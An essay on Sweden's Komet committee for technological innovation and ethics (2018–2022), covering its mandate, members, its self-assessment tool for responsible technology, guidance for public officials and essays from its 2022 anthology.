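# Komet's ethics guidance for artificial intelligence and other new technologies in Sweden, 2018–2022

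## What Komet was and what it meant by ethics

Komet was a committee that the Swedish government set up in 2018 to help law and policy keep up with new technology. The name is short for Kommittén för teknologisk innovation och etik (the Committee for Technological Innovation and Ethics). Jon Simonsson chaired it throughout, until its work ended at the end of 2022. It dealt with artificial intelligence, self-driving vehicles, precision medicine and connected factories, among other subjects. Ethics was in the name from early on, but the government wrote very little about it in the committee's instructions, so most of what Komet meant by the word comes from what its chair, members and staff wrote during their work.

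### What a Swedish committee can and cannot do

A Swedish government usually appoints an inquiry when it wants a question studied before it changes the law. *Kommittéberättelse* (2020), the annual report on all such inquiries that the government (Regeringen) must give parliament, sets out the rules. An inquiry is either one person, called a "special investigator", or a committee with a chair and at least one other member. Experts and secretaries help with the work, and every inquiry belongs to a ministry or to the prime minister's office. Committees are less common than special investigators, and in 2019 only 26 inquiries had both a chair and members. Komet's official number, N 2018:04, shows that it was the fourth inquiry of 2018 under Näringsdepartementet, the enterprise ministry.

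Nothing a committee writes is binding. It submits its proposals to the government, which normally asks agencies, municipalities and interest groups for comments and then decides which, if any, to take further. Only parliament can pass a statute, but a committee can do much of the drafting. Anna Fridén, who ran Komet's secretariat, said in *Increased focus on policy development*, a news item from the Swedish mobility programme Drive Sweden, that Komet had a mandate to write legislative proposals itself or to propose new inquiries.

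Komet could send the government proposals whenever it had them, in almost any policy area, whereas an inquiry usually answers a defined question in a report. In *Teknikutveckling och förvaltning* (2022), Komet's anthology on technology and public administration, Simonsson described such a broad and open task as unusual and as a daring experiment by the government.

### What the government asked for

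The government decided to set up Komet on 16 August 2018, a few weeks before a general election. Komet's instructions are in directive 2018:85, Regeringen's *Samordnad och accelererad policyutveckling kopplad till den fjärde industriella revolutionens teknologier* (2018), or "Coordinated and accelerated policy development linked to the technologies of the fourth industrial revolution". "The fourth industrial revolution" was a popular label at the time for constant connectivity, small and powerful sensors, artificial intelligence and machine learning.

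The government worried that obstacles and unclear rules would hold back useful inventions. Komet was to identify policy problems, help reduce uncertainty about existing rules, and speed up the making of new ones. "Policy" here included statutes, EU and international law, guidelines, standards, financial instruments, and the way authorities apply all of these. Komet was to give special weight to cases where existing policy, or the lack of any, hindered innovation. It was to start with precision medicine, connected industry, and connected and automated vehicles, craft and systems.

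The word *etik* occurs once in the directive, in the background section rather than the part that sets out the task. The government first listed information security, national security, liability and privacy as questions that new technology raises. It then listed ethics among some "other aspects", along with business models, reimbursement models and the risk of digital divides.

The government wanted Komet's members to have experience of policy development and of work across sectors, and a good understanding of technology. It also required legal competence, but no competence in ethics. Komet's proposals did not have to include an ethical assessment, although they did need an analysis of gender equality and of climate and environmental effects and, where relevant, an economic calculation and an assessment of the effect on the EU's internal market.

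The government cared about more than speed. It asked for an "inclusive, safe, secure and efficient" use of new solutions and wanted technology to develop in a way that benefits all citizens, aims that many people would call ethical. But the sentence that sets the committee's purpose puts stronger competitiveness first, and almost every concrete task in the list that follows is about finding obstacles, proposing changes and getting agencies and companies to talk to each other.

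The directive also excluded two subjects: taxes and social contributions, and the digitalisation of the public sector. The second exclusion matters for ethics because automated decisions by public authorities are one of the clearest cases of new technology affecting people who cannot choose another provider. On a plain reading, the government had kept at least part of that subject out of Komet's remit.

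The government issued a second directive, 2021:1, on 7 January 2021. *Tilläggsdirektiv till Kommittén för teknologisk innovation och etik (N 2018:04)* (Regeringen, 2021) moved the deadline for the final report from the end of 2021 to 31 December 2022 and replaced the first focus areas with digital transformation, climate transition and health. The reason was that Komet's work was supposed to build on the government's collaboration programmes with business and research, which the government had since changed. The government also told Komet to contribute to Agenda 2030, the United Nations' plan for sustainable development. The directive added nothing on ethics, and the word appears only in the committee's name.

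It is unclear how "ethics" got into the committee's name, and neither directive contains a reason for it. The earliest official listing, in Regeringen's *Kommittéberättelse* (2019), gives a slightly longer name, Kommittén för *samordnad* ("coordinated") teknologisk innovation och etik. A year later, the name no longer included "coordinated" but still included "ethics".

### Who sat on it and what they produced

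Simonsson became chair on 1 October 2018. According to *Jon Simonsson*, a speaker biography from the Government Transformation Summit, he had built a global software company and then headed the enterprise ministry's department for innovation, research and financing. The biography describes Komet's mission as identifying policy challenges, reducing uncertainty about rules and accelerating policy development. This repeats the 2018 directive almost word for word and again doesn't mention ethics.

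Six members joined on 18 December 2018:

- Charlotte Brogren Karlberg, a research and development director
- Stefan Einhorn, a physician and professor of molecular oncology
- Antje Jackelén, then archbishop of the Church of Sweden
- Rikard Jermsten, a director-general, later writing as head of the Swedish Competition Authority
- Kristina Svahn Starrsjö, a supreme court-level judge
- Erik Thedéen, a director-general who was about to take over Sweden's central bank when Komet closed

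Simonsson said openly that the committee needed members this prominent to get anything done, because it needed credibility to suggest unconventional things to heads of agencies and sceptical ministry officials. An archbishop is a surprising choice for a body whose written task was faster policy development. The government seems to have chosen Jackelén and Einhorn to give substance to the word "ethics" in the committee's name, but this is an inference, since the official lists give only titles and dates and assign nobody responsibility for ethics.

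The members had a small secretariat, which Fridén led from January 2019. It had five people at the end of that year. Twelve experts joined in July 2019, and more than half of them had ministry job titles. The 2018 directive required a reference group from business, universities, agencies and other organisations to help Komet set priorities. It also allowed the secretariat to place one person at the World Economic Forum's centre for technology policy in San Francisco.

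Komet's final report, SOU 2022:68, divides the work into four tracks and three focus areas. The three areas are presumably those of the 2021 directive. The report's title translates roughly as "Renew the tactics in step with the technology", with a subtitle about a responsible, innovative and collaborative administration. In a consultation response on climate policy, Komet said it handed over the report on 13 December 2022 and highlighted one of its proposals, a "collaboration accelerator" for questions that cut across sectors.

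By then Komet had, by Simonsson's count, issued over 70 publications, sent the government about thirty submissions with policy material and held a large number of open events. Some of the publications belonged to two running series, *Komet informerar* ("Komet informs") and *Komet kommenterar* ("Komet comments"). That is a lot of output for a committee with a handful of staff and four years. Its effect is less clear. Simonsson wrote that several ministries had acted quickly on Komet's proposals and that he was proud of it, but he named no examples in that essay, and he was hardly neutral.

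### Responsible technology

The government had not told Komet what ethics was to mean, so Komet worked with its own idea, *ansvarsfull teknik* (responsible technology). *Responsible Tech* (2020), the OECD Observatory of Public Sector Innovation (OPSI)'s catalogue entry for Komet's online self-assessment tool, gives a definition in English. Responsible technology there means taking an ethical approach to developing, using and spreading new technology, so that it helps make society environmentally, socially and economically sustainable.

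The definition is usefully broad. It applies to any new technology, including drones, gene tests and algorithms. It also extends beyond invention, so a hospital that buys a system and a company that resells it have responsibilities too, even if neither wrote any of the code.

The definition is weak because "ethical approach" has no content of its own. Its content comes from the second half, which refers to social, environmental and economic sustainability. This is little help in deciding whether a particular use of face recognition is acceptable. Privacy, fairness and human dignity might all count as social sustainability, but the definition does not name them or specify how much any of them should weigh against the environment or the economy.

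Komet included economic sustainability in its definition of responsible conduct, whereas people often see ethics as an outside limit on business. Under this definition, a firm that abandons a useful product because the rules are unclear may also have fallen slightly short of its responsibilities. The definition fits a committee whose job was to remove obstacles to innovation, and it probably explains how Komet could take on ethics without feeling that it was working against its own directive. At the very end, in another consultation response, Komet still described its proposals as ways for public administration to promote innovation together with responsible development and use of new technology.

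### Simonsson's case for better rules

Komet's chair, Simonsson, makes the fullest argument for why the two belong together in *Responsible innovation requires new workways, and courage*. He wrote it during the coronavirus pandemic, when businesses and authorities had gone digital almost overnight, and The Living Library, a digest of writing on governance, carried a long extract. He began by observing that 5G, AI, drones, self-driving vehicles and medical knowledge were all available, and that most of the rules around them were written for a completely different setting.

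Simonsson argued that rules are good and usually have a sound purpose, such as protecting democratic rights or privacy, or steering development in some direction. But lawmaking takes time, and technology now spreads faster than lawmakers can work. Simonsson considered this delay dangerous because it leaves privacy, the economy and the environment exposed, and because gaps in the law can let in solutions that nobody wanted. Simonsson therefore asked for a middle way, with clear and future-proof rules that lawmakers develop using legally safe methods and that also make ethical and sustainable innovation easier.

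His anthology essay illustrates the failures he had in mind with two examples from England, which regulated one technology too late and another too heavily. After the spinning jenny arrived, England took more than thirty years to pass laws against child labour and for compulsory schooling. A later law required someone to walk in front of every motor car waving a red flag, and by his account the car industry grew up in France, Germany and the United States instead.

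That much is persuasive, but it is harder to say whether a rule can be clear, future-proof and friendly to innovation all at once. Simonsson raised this as a question in the article and gave no example of such a rule. Jermsten, writing as a lawyer in the anthology, gave a partial answer. Lawmakers have traditionally tried to make law technology-neutral, worded so that it works whatever equipment people use. Jermsten still thought this was right but no longer enough in many areas, and wrote that lawmakers sometimes have to build up new rules step by step as the technology develops. He gave drones and digital surveillance as examples of fields that had developed quickly and had some problems. Courts take time to rule, and in the meantime a supervisory authority can issue interim decisions or say publicly how it interprets the law, so that people who want to do the right thing know what applies.

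This proposal is more practical than Simonsson's, and it changes what "future-proof" means. A rule that lawmakers revise every few years is designed to be easy to change rather than to last. That is a drawback for the people the rule protects, who also want to know where they stand, and a court may later find that an authority's early reading of the law was wrong. Jermsten seems to have thought these drawbacks were acceptable. He wanted authorities to be braver about giving quick answers even when no unambiguous answer existed.

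Simonsson also called for courage, in his case from the public sector, which he thought has to permit and be willing to try new things. In the same article he warned that when almost everything is possible, we must place particularly high demands on the compass, and he added that during the pandemic "ethical boundaries have been moved for the use of surveillance technology". He did not say which technology or country he meant, or whether the move was justified, but in context the remark reads as unease. Health authorities had an urgent and legitimate reason to know where people were and whom they met, but people also had a legitimate interest in being left alone.

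Komet called this kind of case a *målkonflikt*, or goal conflict, in which two legitimate public aims pull in different directions. Simonsson described pointing out such conflicts to the government as part of Komet's job. The idea is much more useful than the definition of responsible technology, because anyone who uses it has to name what they would be giving up. In the anthology, he called the handling of complex goal conflicts the core of a living democracy.

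Simonsson called innovation a matter of survival because he saw no route to a sustainable society without it. He thought the state should handle goal conflicts more strategically and perhaps compromise on certain other values that matter in the shorter term, for instance within state administration. He believed that much of what ministries and agencies do is governed by always doing things "the right way", and that this could not be the most important thing. He did not say which values he would compromise on. Few would object if he meant paperwork and habit, but doing things the right way is also how an authority treats like cases alike and lets people appeal, and someone harmed by a surveillance system might consider those protections most important.

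## The online self-assessment tool for responsible technology

In 2020 Komet turned its idea of responsible technology into an online self-assessment tool for organisations. Users answered structured questions about a technology they were working on and got a list of next steps. Komet didn't need approval from a ministry or parliament for the tool, which was probably part of its appeal to a committee that thought lawmaking was too slow.

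### Evidence that the tool was Komet's

The OECD OPSI entry for the "Responsible Tech: Self-Assessment Tool" lists Sweden as the country and 2020 as the year, but it names no publisher and refers only to "the resource authors". It is therefore an inference, though a fairly safe one, that the tool is Komet's.

The best evidence for the tool is *Responsible Tech Seminar*, a short, undated notice from the Swedish Center for Digital Innovation, a research centre. The centre had joined Komet's representatives on a panel at Sweden's annual National Innovation Week, where they discussed a new tool Komet had developed to help organisations use technology ethically. The notice doesn't name the tool, but the titles of the seminar and the tool both include the words "Responsible Tech".

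The wording also matches. In his article on responsible innovation, Simonsson wrote that Komet worked for innovation and competitiveness while ensuring that new technology was "safe and secure", a phrase that appears twice in the short catalogue entry. The OECD site also has a post about Komet's work, so its editors knew of the committee. It is hard to think of another Swedish body that fits.

OPSI's catalogue still has a description of the tool, but it is unclear whether the tool itself is still online, since Komet closed at the end of 2022. Another organisation could have taken it over, because the licence lets anyone copy and adapt the material for non-commercial purposes if they credit the source. Neither the catalogue entry nor the seminar notice gives figures on testing or use.

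### What users did

The tool was for people doing "tech development work" and for organisations that wanted to introduce a technology. The OECD OPSI description does not limit it to companies, so a hospital, university or public agency could also have used it.

Users could turn to the tool at several stages. The entry lists "intervention" (almost certainly a slip for "invention"), development, distribution, and the search for new ways to apply existing technologies inside an organisation. The last of these matters because most organisations never invent anything. They buy a finished product and use it, perhaps in a way its maker hadn't considered, and can easily assume that somebody else has already dealt with the ethics.

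The entry describes the purpose of the questions but doesn't quote them or give their number. Users were to "consolidate baselines", which seems to mean agreeing on the minimum they needed in place to act safely and securely. They were also to explore potential risks, present and long-term, and to discuss different perspectives and how to balance them. At the end they received a list of concrete actions. The tool came with a glossary and a question-and-answer section, which would have helped people new to this kind of assessment.

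In an invented example, a municipality wants to put fall sensors in the bedrooms of a care home. The sensors are already on the market, so this is a new application of an existing technology. The baseline might be that somebody always answers an alarm and that only care staff can see the data. One present risk is that a sensor misses a fall. A long-term risk is that the municipality cuts the night shift because the sensors seem to work, and residents then see fewer people. Residents, relatives, night staff and the finance department will all see this differently. The assessment might end with instructions to ask the residents first, try the sensors in one corridor, and keep the night shift unchanged until the results are in.

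None of this requires advanced ethics, and most people in the care home could have come up with it in an informal conversation. But someone has to arrange that conversation, and a tool of this kind gives them a reason to do so before the municipality signs the contract.

The description of the risks is less reassuring. Users explored the risks of "forgoing responsibility" when they developed new technology. These could be harm to other people or to the organisation itself, for example through lost customers or a lawsuit. The two often go together, but a firm can also harm others for years without anybody tracing it back. If the questions were mainly about risks to the firm itself, such a firm would have found little to worry about.

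The other is the word "perspectives", which is softer than Komet's own term, "goal conflict". People with different perspectives may only need to talk, but a goal conflict requires someone to give something up. If no question required users to write down what would be given up and who would bear the loss, the tool left out Komet's best idea.

### Voluntary, general and without a score

Using the tool was voluntary, and Komet had no power to require it. The OECD OPSI entry mentions no score, pass mark, certificate or outside check of the answers. The catalogue groups the tool with design methods such as the Design Thinking Canvas and Adobe's Kickbox, an innovation process that Adobe made for its own staff and then gave away. That grouping seems about right, because the tool was a way of working on a project, and nobody could have used the result to show a customer or a regulator that a product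 was acceptable.

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which the OECD also lists, has around 60 questions about business processes, data and system design, and the answers produce an impact level for an automated decision system. It was designed with a Canadian government directive on automated decisions in mind. A government can attach duties to an impact level, which it can't do with a list of suggestions that only the user has seen.

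PLUTO, a University of Vienna tool that assesses the public value of data use, goes further and calculates a score. Each answer is weighted, with expected benefits on one axis and risks on the other, and the total rises with more benefit or less risk. PLUTO's developers published the weights and their reasons for them, with a caveat about putting a number on such a complex concept. The score may well be spurious, but critics can find the weight given to a particular risk in the appendix and argue that it is too low. Komet's tool left the weighing to the user, so outsiders had no weights to dispute.

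Covering every technology also had a disadvantage for Komet, because the questions had to be broad. A question that makes sense for a drone, a gene test and a recruitment algorithm can be about who might be harmed, for instance, but not about flight paths, incidental findings or training data. The user then has to know enough to make it specific. The Canadian tool covers one kind of system, so it can include direct questions about that system's data and design.

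The result then depends on who answers and how honestly. A team that assesses its own product usually wants it to go ahead, and even an honest team may get a reassuring result because it doesn't know what could go wrong. Komet recognised this problem within the state. In Komet's *Bättre konsekvensutredningar*, a consultation response on better impact assessments, Simonsson described a proposal for government inquiries running at the same time to share staff, so that each could draw on people who knew about technology, economics or design methods. A small company filling in an online questionnaire alone has the same gap in knowledge but no other team to borrow staff from.

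### How it compares with 127 other tools

Komet was one of many organisations making such tools. A 2024 scoping review, which maps a field instead of testing a hypothesis, examined 127 tools. The reviewers worked from RRI Tools, an online collection funded by the European Union and a Spanish banking foundation. RRI stands for "responsible research and innovation", the EU's label for the idea that researchers and innovators should take responsibility for the social consequences of their work.

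The collection held 1,623 contributions when the reviewers searched it between September 2021 and April 2022. They kept the 174 entries marked both as tools and as dealing with ethics. They then read each description and dropped entries that had nothing to do with research or innovation, weren't tools in themselves or had dead links. For the remaining 127, they copied out the stated purpose, the intended user and any definition of ethics, and decided among themselves what type of tool each one was and when in a project people would use it.

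The reviewers knew of the OECD catalogue that lists Komet's tool, but didn't use the catalogue because it isn't specifically about technology ethics. Their figures therefore describe this type of tool in general, and how far each criticism applies to Komet's tool has to be worked out separately.

The reviewers' most serious finding was that few tools were meant for use after delivery. They classed 69 tools as training or preparation and 54 as support during development. Only three were for use after delivery, including a quality mark for robots and AI products that an independent expert group had evaluated. The reviewers thought this neglected a good deal, since people change a technology by using it and nobody can foresee all the results. In the care home, for example, the night shift might shrink two years after the sensors were installed, when nobody remembered the questionnaire any more.

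Komet's tool did a little better than most here, because it covered distribution and new uses of old technology. On the available description, though, the criticism mostly holds. Komet's definition of responsible technology includes *using* it, but the stages in the catalogue entry stop at about the point where an organisation has brought a technology in and ordinary use starts. The entry mentions no follow-up and no reminder to go through the questions again, although users could have put a review date on their list of actions, and the tool may have suggested one.

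A self-assessment tool can also cover later stages. TechEthos' *Societal Readiness Tool*, from a later EU-funded project, combines an assessment with guidelines, examples of how people might violate them, and remedies that apply during design, during deployment and in the setting where people use the product. The examples also help where guidelines are vague, because it is much easier to recognise a bad case than to apply a principle.

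The reviewers also complained that the tools were vague. Of the 127 tools, 77 had no account of the ethical framework behind words like "ethics" and "responsibility". Others had a definition that didn't help much. One tool's definition was that ethics helps people navigate what is right and wrong in their work, and the reviewers objected that ethical traditions differ widely on what is right.

Komet defined its term, so the simplest form of this criticism does not apply. But an ethicist who puts individual rights first and one who judges by total benefit could both accept the definition and still disagree about almost every difficult case.

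The reviewers were less critical of tools that drew on the research literature about responsible innovation. *The Societal Readiness Thinking Tool* (Bernstein, Nielsen and colleagues, 2022) describes one such tool, intended to help researchers make their projects more responsive to society's values, needs and expectations. Even there, the reviewers wanted to know more about the designers' own ethical and political assumptions. The responsible innovation literature usually works with four principles: anticipating consequences, reflecting on one's own aims, including other people, and responding to what one learns. Komet's tool covers long-term risks, which is a form of anticipation, and perspectives, which might amount to inclusion if users asked the people concerned instead of imagining their views. It is again weak on responding to what one learns, because that takes time and continued monitoring.

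Komet's tool had vague questions, but it was open to all technologies, so the reviewers' complaint about subject matter doesn't apply to it. When a tool in the review focused on one technology, that technology was almost always digital, most often artificial intelligence, and the reviewers worried that less fashionable technologies were being ignored.

The reviewers warned of the "PDFization" of ethics. Most of the tools were guides, and 25 were PDF files. Some of these were checklists of items to tick off. The reviewers doubted that people learn much by reading tips, and preferred card games and simulations in which players have to make decisions with no correct answer known in advance. Komet's tool was interactive and ended in actions, so it was more than a document to read. It may still have been a checklist, depending on the form of its questions. Almost everybody will tick yes to "Have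 you considered privacy?", but "Who would object to this, and why?" is much harder to answer without thinking. The emphasis on discussing perspectives suggests that at least some of Komet's questions were open-ended.

### The case for and against lists of questions

The general objection to ethics tools is that they make organisations look responsible with very little effort, which critics call ethics washing. A company develops the product it wanted anyway, fills in a form near the end and mentions the form in its annual report. Ethics becomes an extra step instead of part of the design, and the people with the least power over the product are usually absent when the team answers the questions. A fixed list can also narrow users' idea of ethics to the items on it.

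I would expect Komet's tool to be a poor instrument for ethics washing, however.

Users got no certificate or score to show others, and they had less reason to lie on a form that nobody else would read. But an organisation would spend time on a voluntary questionnaire only if it already cared about responsible technology, so the firms that most needed the tool were the least likely to use it.

A more basic defence is that people who work on a product every day stop noticing things about it, and a good question can make them look again. Some ethicists call this the Socratic approach. It is cheap, which suits organisations that will never employ an ethicist, and it leaves the decision with the people who know the product and will have to carry the decision out. The 2024 reviewers took a similar approach, choosing to close with questions for toolkit designers rather than a checklist for better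 toolkits. Their questions were about how a tool frames responsibility, for whom, and which technologies it leaves out.

Their stronger argument is that people need feedback and other people in order to change how they think, and a website provides little of either. Five colleagues who argue over the answers, with a resident's daughter in the room, would get far more from the same questions than one project manager who answers them alone.

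The review can't show how much such tools change in practice, because the reviewers studied how designers had built the tools and didn't follow the people who used them. To find out, a researcher would have to compare similar projects with and without the questions, and count how often teams changed or dropped their plans.

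## Guidance for public bodies and material for public discussion

Komet also wrote guidance for the people who run public authorities. Simonsson's essay in Komet's 2022 anthology lists three models that the committee developed for them. One uses a story about three stonecutters, another sets out how an authority can be innovative and collaborative, and the third is about four cornerstones of an innovative administration. All three imply something about what a good official owes other people, though none has the word "ethics" in its title.

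### Three stonecutters and a cathedral

In *What can public sector governance learn from three stone cutters?*, Simonsson retells a story he heard from a strategy professor in Boston. A traveller asks three men what they are doing with some stones. The first says he is cutting stones, the second that he is trying to support his family, and the third that he is building a cathedral.

Simonsson treated the three answers as levels of public responsibility. At the lowest level, an authority does its own task productively and within the law. At the next, it looks at itself from outside and starts from what citizens and companies need. At the highest, it works for a society that is sustainable for present and future generations. He thought Sweden, like most countries, ran its public sector mainly at the lowest level. He wanted a balance between all three, with incentives and penalties at each.

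A hypothetical clerk who handles building permits would work at the lowest level by deciding each application correctly and on time. The clerk would reach the next level by asking why so many applicants misunderstand the form, and the highest level by telling the ministry that the rules lead builders to use wasteful materials.

The ethical claim is that officials should do more than perform their own jobs correctly. Simonsson could cite the Swedish constitution, which requires public bodies to promote sustainable development for present and future generations. In the anthology he admitted that this provision carries little weight against more specific statutes, so an official who puts the wider goal ahead of an ordinary rule has weak legal support.

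The story also fits public administration poorly. The second man works for his own family, and the closest equivalent in an authority would be protecting its own budget. More seriously, Simonsson put obeying the law on the bottom level, together with productivity. He didn't suggest that anyone should ignore the law, but the man who cuts the stones properly is clearly not the story's hero. Yet lawful, careful work is what matters most to somebody whose benefit an authority has just withdrawn.

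Simonsson wanted auditors to look more at overall goals and learning, and less at numbers. His example was the communist planned economy, where whalers nearly wiped out the whales to meet a target for total catch weight. This is a fair warning about bad targets, but he didn't discuss how outsiders also use numbers to discover that an authority treats one group worse than another.

### Trying things on a small scale

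The 2019 model is called *Förstå, försök och förändra i samverkan* (understand, try and change in collaboration). Simonsson's stonecutter article describes three matching steps without naming the model. Politicians and officials first build a shared understanding of a technology, its implications and what citizens expect. They then test new solutions under real conditions. Finally, they gradually change rules and procedures together with businesses, civil society and researchers.

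In Komet's anthology, Martin Sparr, a manager at the state's financial management authority, gives a good example of the first step. It comes from a 2013–2014 inquiry into domestic violence, before Komet existed, which brought together police, prosecutors, social services, the hospital and women's shelters in the town of Södertälje to go through actual incidents. One police officer said he was ashamed that he had no idea how social services worked. The officials lacked an understanding of each other, and no new technology was involved.

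An official who followed the model would run a limited trial early instead of waiting for a complete analysis. Simonsson based this on research into complexity. When the parts of a problem affect each other unpredictably, expert analysis in advance is less useful, and the only way to make progress is to try something, learn from it and adjust. He also thought that changing everything at once without a trial was riskier.

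The moral claim here is that refusing to try new technology can also be irresponsible. Simonsson came close to making it when he wrote that carrying on as before was not an option. Ingrid Petersson, who led the research council Formas until 2022 and was not a member of Komet, put it most plainly in her anthology essay, where she wrote that not using new technology can also be a fateful decision.

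Petersson wanted different degrees of caution for different technologies, not general approval from authorities. She mentioned a moratorium on large-scale attempts to limit the effects of sunlight on the climate. She also complained that societies had often introduced inventions on a large scale with only the benefits in mind. Researchers found the harm much later, when people could no longer easily do without them.

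Her claim is hard to deny, because a hospital that fails to use a good treatment harms patients even if they never find out. But the same argument can justify almost any trial unless its supporters have to say whom a refusal would harm and how badly.

The third model, from 2022, is titled *En innovativ förvaltning bygger på fyra hörnstenar* (an innovative administration rests on four cornerstones). Simonsson's essay does not list the four, so it is unclear what each would require of an official. The title suggests that the whole administration should be built for innovation, which would be a useful addition to the other two models because they depend heavily on courage. Simonsson conceded that it is not easy for a single civil servant or agency head to put the whole before their own authority.

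### Morning conversations with Vinnova

Komet also held open conversations with Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency. These were webcasts of an hour or less, at eight in the morning, for anyone interested in technology, ethics and innovation.

The conversation on 5 February 2020 was about personal privacy. Vinnova's English invitation, *Integrity as the key to responsible innovation* (2020), is a machine translation that renders the Swedish word *integritet* as "integrity", though here it means privacy. Simonsson chaired a panel of three agency heads: Lena Lindgren Schelin of the data protection authority, Susanne Ås Sivborg of the land survey and Darja Isaksson of Vinnova.

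The organisers asked how Sweden could have both privacy and competitiveness, and whether protecting individuals could be a long-term competitive advantage. They also asked whether people working on privacy could learn from intellectual property law how to improve profitability. These are reasonable questions, but they are all about avoiding the conflict between privacy and competitiveness, since nobody has to choose if privacy is profitable. The invitation does not mention the harder case of a product that earns more by collecting more data, though Lindgren Schelin may well have raised it at the meeting.

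On 30 November 2021, the panel in Vinnova's *Open conversation* (2021) discussed whether rules were keeping up with climate change. The panellists were the national coordinator for a fossil-free Sweden, a county governor who had been a minister, and Jermsten from Komet. The organisers wanted to hear whether authorities, companies and politicians saw technology and rules in the same way.

On 31 March 2022 the subject was technology in the media. Vinnova's *Open conversation* (2022) includes a question on whether the people behind a technology think the media describe it correctly and reasonably. It has no matching question about the people a technology affects.

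Maria Gunther, science editor at the newspaper Dagens Nyheter, was on that panel and later wrote for the anthology. She said journalists make the mistake of presenting technology either as what will save us or as the root of all evil. One of her examples was a headline that called a planned mine at Kallak devastating for reindeer herding. She accepted that the mine threatened the herders, but argued that society also needs metals for wind turbines and electric cars, and that a journalist who picks one angle has already taken a side.

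Gunther added that five highly qualified researchers can read the same study on nuclear power and the climate and reach five different conclusions, because they value the benefits and harms differently. This matters for Komet's models because an authority can run a good trial and still face the same disagreement afterwards.

### Who has to object

Komet published the anthology, SOU 2022:63, in December 2022. Komet gave each invited writer a theme, and Simonsson writes in the foreword that each author is responsible for their own chapter. The essays therefore do not represent Komet's position, even when the author was a Komet member.

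Einhorn wrote a fairy tale about each person's responsibility in a time of new technology. In it, two orphans, bold Isak and cautious Ivan, fight over how high to put their treehouse. A nurse tells them that a very thin line separates courage from stupidity and caution from cowardice, and that people must be able to hold two thoughts at once.

Years later a king wants to mass-produce a fertiliser that could double the harvests, and picks Ivan to lead the work. Ivan concludes that the fertiliser might ruin the soil and refuses. The king sentences him to death for treason, but lets him go after Isak speaks up for him.

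The moral, that people who see both sides are valuable and need someone to defend them, is a good one for a civil service. Ivan had tried to reach the king before the ceremony, but the guards stopped him, and by then the king had already decided on the fertiliser. An authority that wants to hear honest doubts needs a way for staff to raise them before the boss has announced the project.

The tale never settles what to do about the fertiliser. Ivan himself says it might end the famine or cause a disaster, and the story ends with the two friends laughing about their treehouse while the kingdom still runs short of food in dry years.

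Niklas Adalberth's essay gives a real example of someone acting on his doubts. He co-founded the payments company Klarna and left after eleven years, partly because its business relied on people consuming more. He had sold shares worth 85 million kronor by then, and most people with doubts about their employer can't afford to act on them in this way.

### Who pays and who is left out

Lars Sandman, a professor who heads a national centre for priorities in health care, started with what he called one of the dullest objections to new technology, that we can't afford it. When a health service spends money on one group, it cannot spend that money on another. It is usually easy to see who gains from a new insulin pump or gene therapy, but much harder to see who has to wait longer as a result. Sandman observed that politicians often say they want to prioritise new technology but seldom say whose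 care they would ration to pay for it.

Swedish law requires health care priorities to be open and based on explicit principles. Patients with greater needs get relatively more, and the cost has to be reasonable in relation to the benefit. The health service may not distinguish between patients by social or economic position, earlier choices, lifestyle or age in years.

Sandman used some cases to show how far the principles help. New devices for diabetes can monitor blood sugar continuously, but giving them to everyone would have been enormously expensive. The principles helped identify the patients with the most severe disease and the most to gain. They were less helpful in deciding whether a child should lose the device at eighteen, or whether patients could pay extra to upgrade a basic model, which would favour those with money.

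A gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy, a rare disease, cost about 20 million kronor for a single dose. It would pay for itself in roughly ten years if the effect lasted for life, but the studies covered only three years. The health service can stop an ordinary treatment when it fails, but in this case it had already spent the money. The decision-makers assumed that the effect would last a very long time and negotiated agreements to reduce the financial risk. Sandman wrote that nobody yet knew whether they had decided well.

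Some people lose out even when a technology is free. Jonna Bornemark, a philosophy professor, and Edwin Gold, a museum teacher and philosophy student, ask who speaks for those who cannot take up new technology themselves. They give the example of one of their fathers, who finds it almost impossible to get BankID, the Swedish electronic identification, onto his phone and increasingly hard to take part in society without it. They place him on the same scale as insects killed by pesticides, because they see both as "the wrong kind of subject" for the technology around them.

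Bornemark and Gold saw two problems with the obvious answer of appointing someone to speak for him. The speaker uses language shaped by other people's experience, and may be serving their own needs without noticing. An ethics that treats everyone as equal, rational citizens does not solve this, because it leaves out people who don't fit the ideal. Bornemark and Gold preferred to accept that some relationships are unequal, such as that between a parent and a newborn, and to give the stronger party more responsibility.

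The essay suggests participatory design, in which engineers and pensioners work out a solution that neither group could have found alone. It also points to countries that have given rivers and lakes legal rights. Its advice on listening is much better than its advice on what to do when the engineers and pensioners still disagree.

### What technology can do without politics

Karim Jebari, a philosopher at the Institute for Futures Studies, doubted that technology solves social problems on its own. He argued that vaccines stopped covid only because people took them, and that in some countries people trusted each other too little for enough of them to get vaccinated. He also argued that every technology creates new problems, which at best are less troublesome than the old ones.

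In his best example, the refrigerator, governments banned the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, and manufacturers quickly developed new coolants. The ban comes close to the clear, innovation-friendly kind of rule that Simonsson wanted, although people who want faster innovation tend to worry about prohibitions.

Jebari was also sceptical of promises about new technology. The first virtual-reality headset dates from 1968, and a technology described as on its way may be forty or fifty years off. To address climate change, he would rely mainly on technology that people already use under real conditions. This limits the claim that refusing new technology is irresponsible, since an authority that waits for a promising prototype may be neglecting a less exciting technology that already works.

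### Which values should give way

Simonsson's stonecutter article suggests which short-term values he might compromise on for the sake of innovation. He wrote there that experiments go against fundamental beliefs in the public sector, such as treating everybody the same and not spending public money on uncertain projects.

An authority can lose a little money on a failed trial without wronging anyone much, but unequal treatment is harder to justify. A six-month trial in one municipality treats its residents differently, though the authority can let people refuse and can extend or withdraw the service afterwards. The inequality is more serious if one patient keeps the better insulin pump for years because she can pay for it.

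Helena Lindberg, Sweden's auditor-general, gave Simonsson some support. She thought security concerns could dampen new ideas, though she did not consider them unimportant. Sweden once had more than 400 separate radio systems for its public services, and the fire brigade in one municipality could not talk to the police or to the neighbouring brigade. By her account, the government did not dare to require municipalities and regions to join a common system, a case in which respecting established arrangements was irresponsible.

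However, most of what Sandman, Bornemark and Gold wanted to protect is not short-term. A person without BankID will still be without it in ten years. Simonsson did worry about people who lose out, and wrote that innovation can open sinkholes in society. But he wanted to deal with these because citizens might otherwise turn against innovation, as the yellow-vest protesters did in France. That reason doesn't extend to the people Bornemark and Gold were writing about, who are unable to make trouble.

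Future generations cannot speak for themselves either, and Simonsson's cathedral builder claims to speak for them. He may be right, but because they cannot object, an official can justify a great deal in their name.

Simonsson's argument therefore works well against habit and divided responsibilities, but less well against concerns about fairness. Komet gave officials ways to distinguish between these obstacles and a way to test whether something works. A trial can show how often a sensor misses a fall, but not how much privacy a resident should give up for the sensor. Sandman's principles, which come from health law rather than from Komet, go further by setting out whose need comes first.

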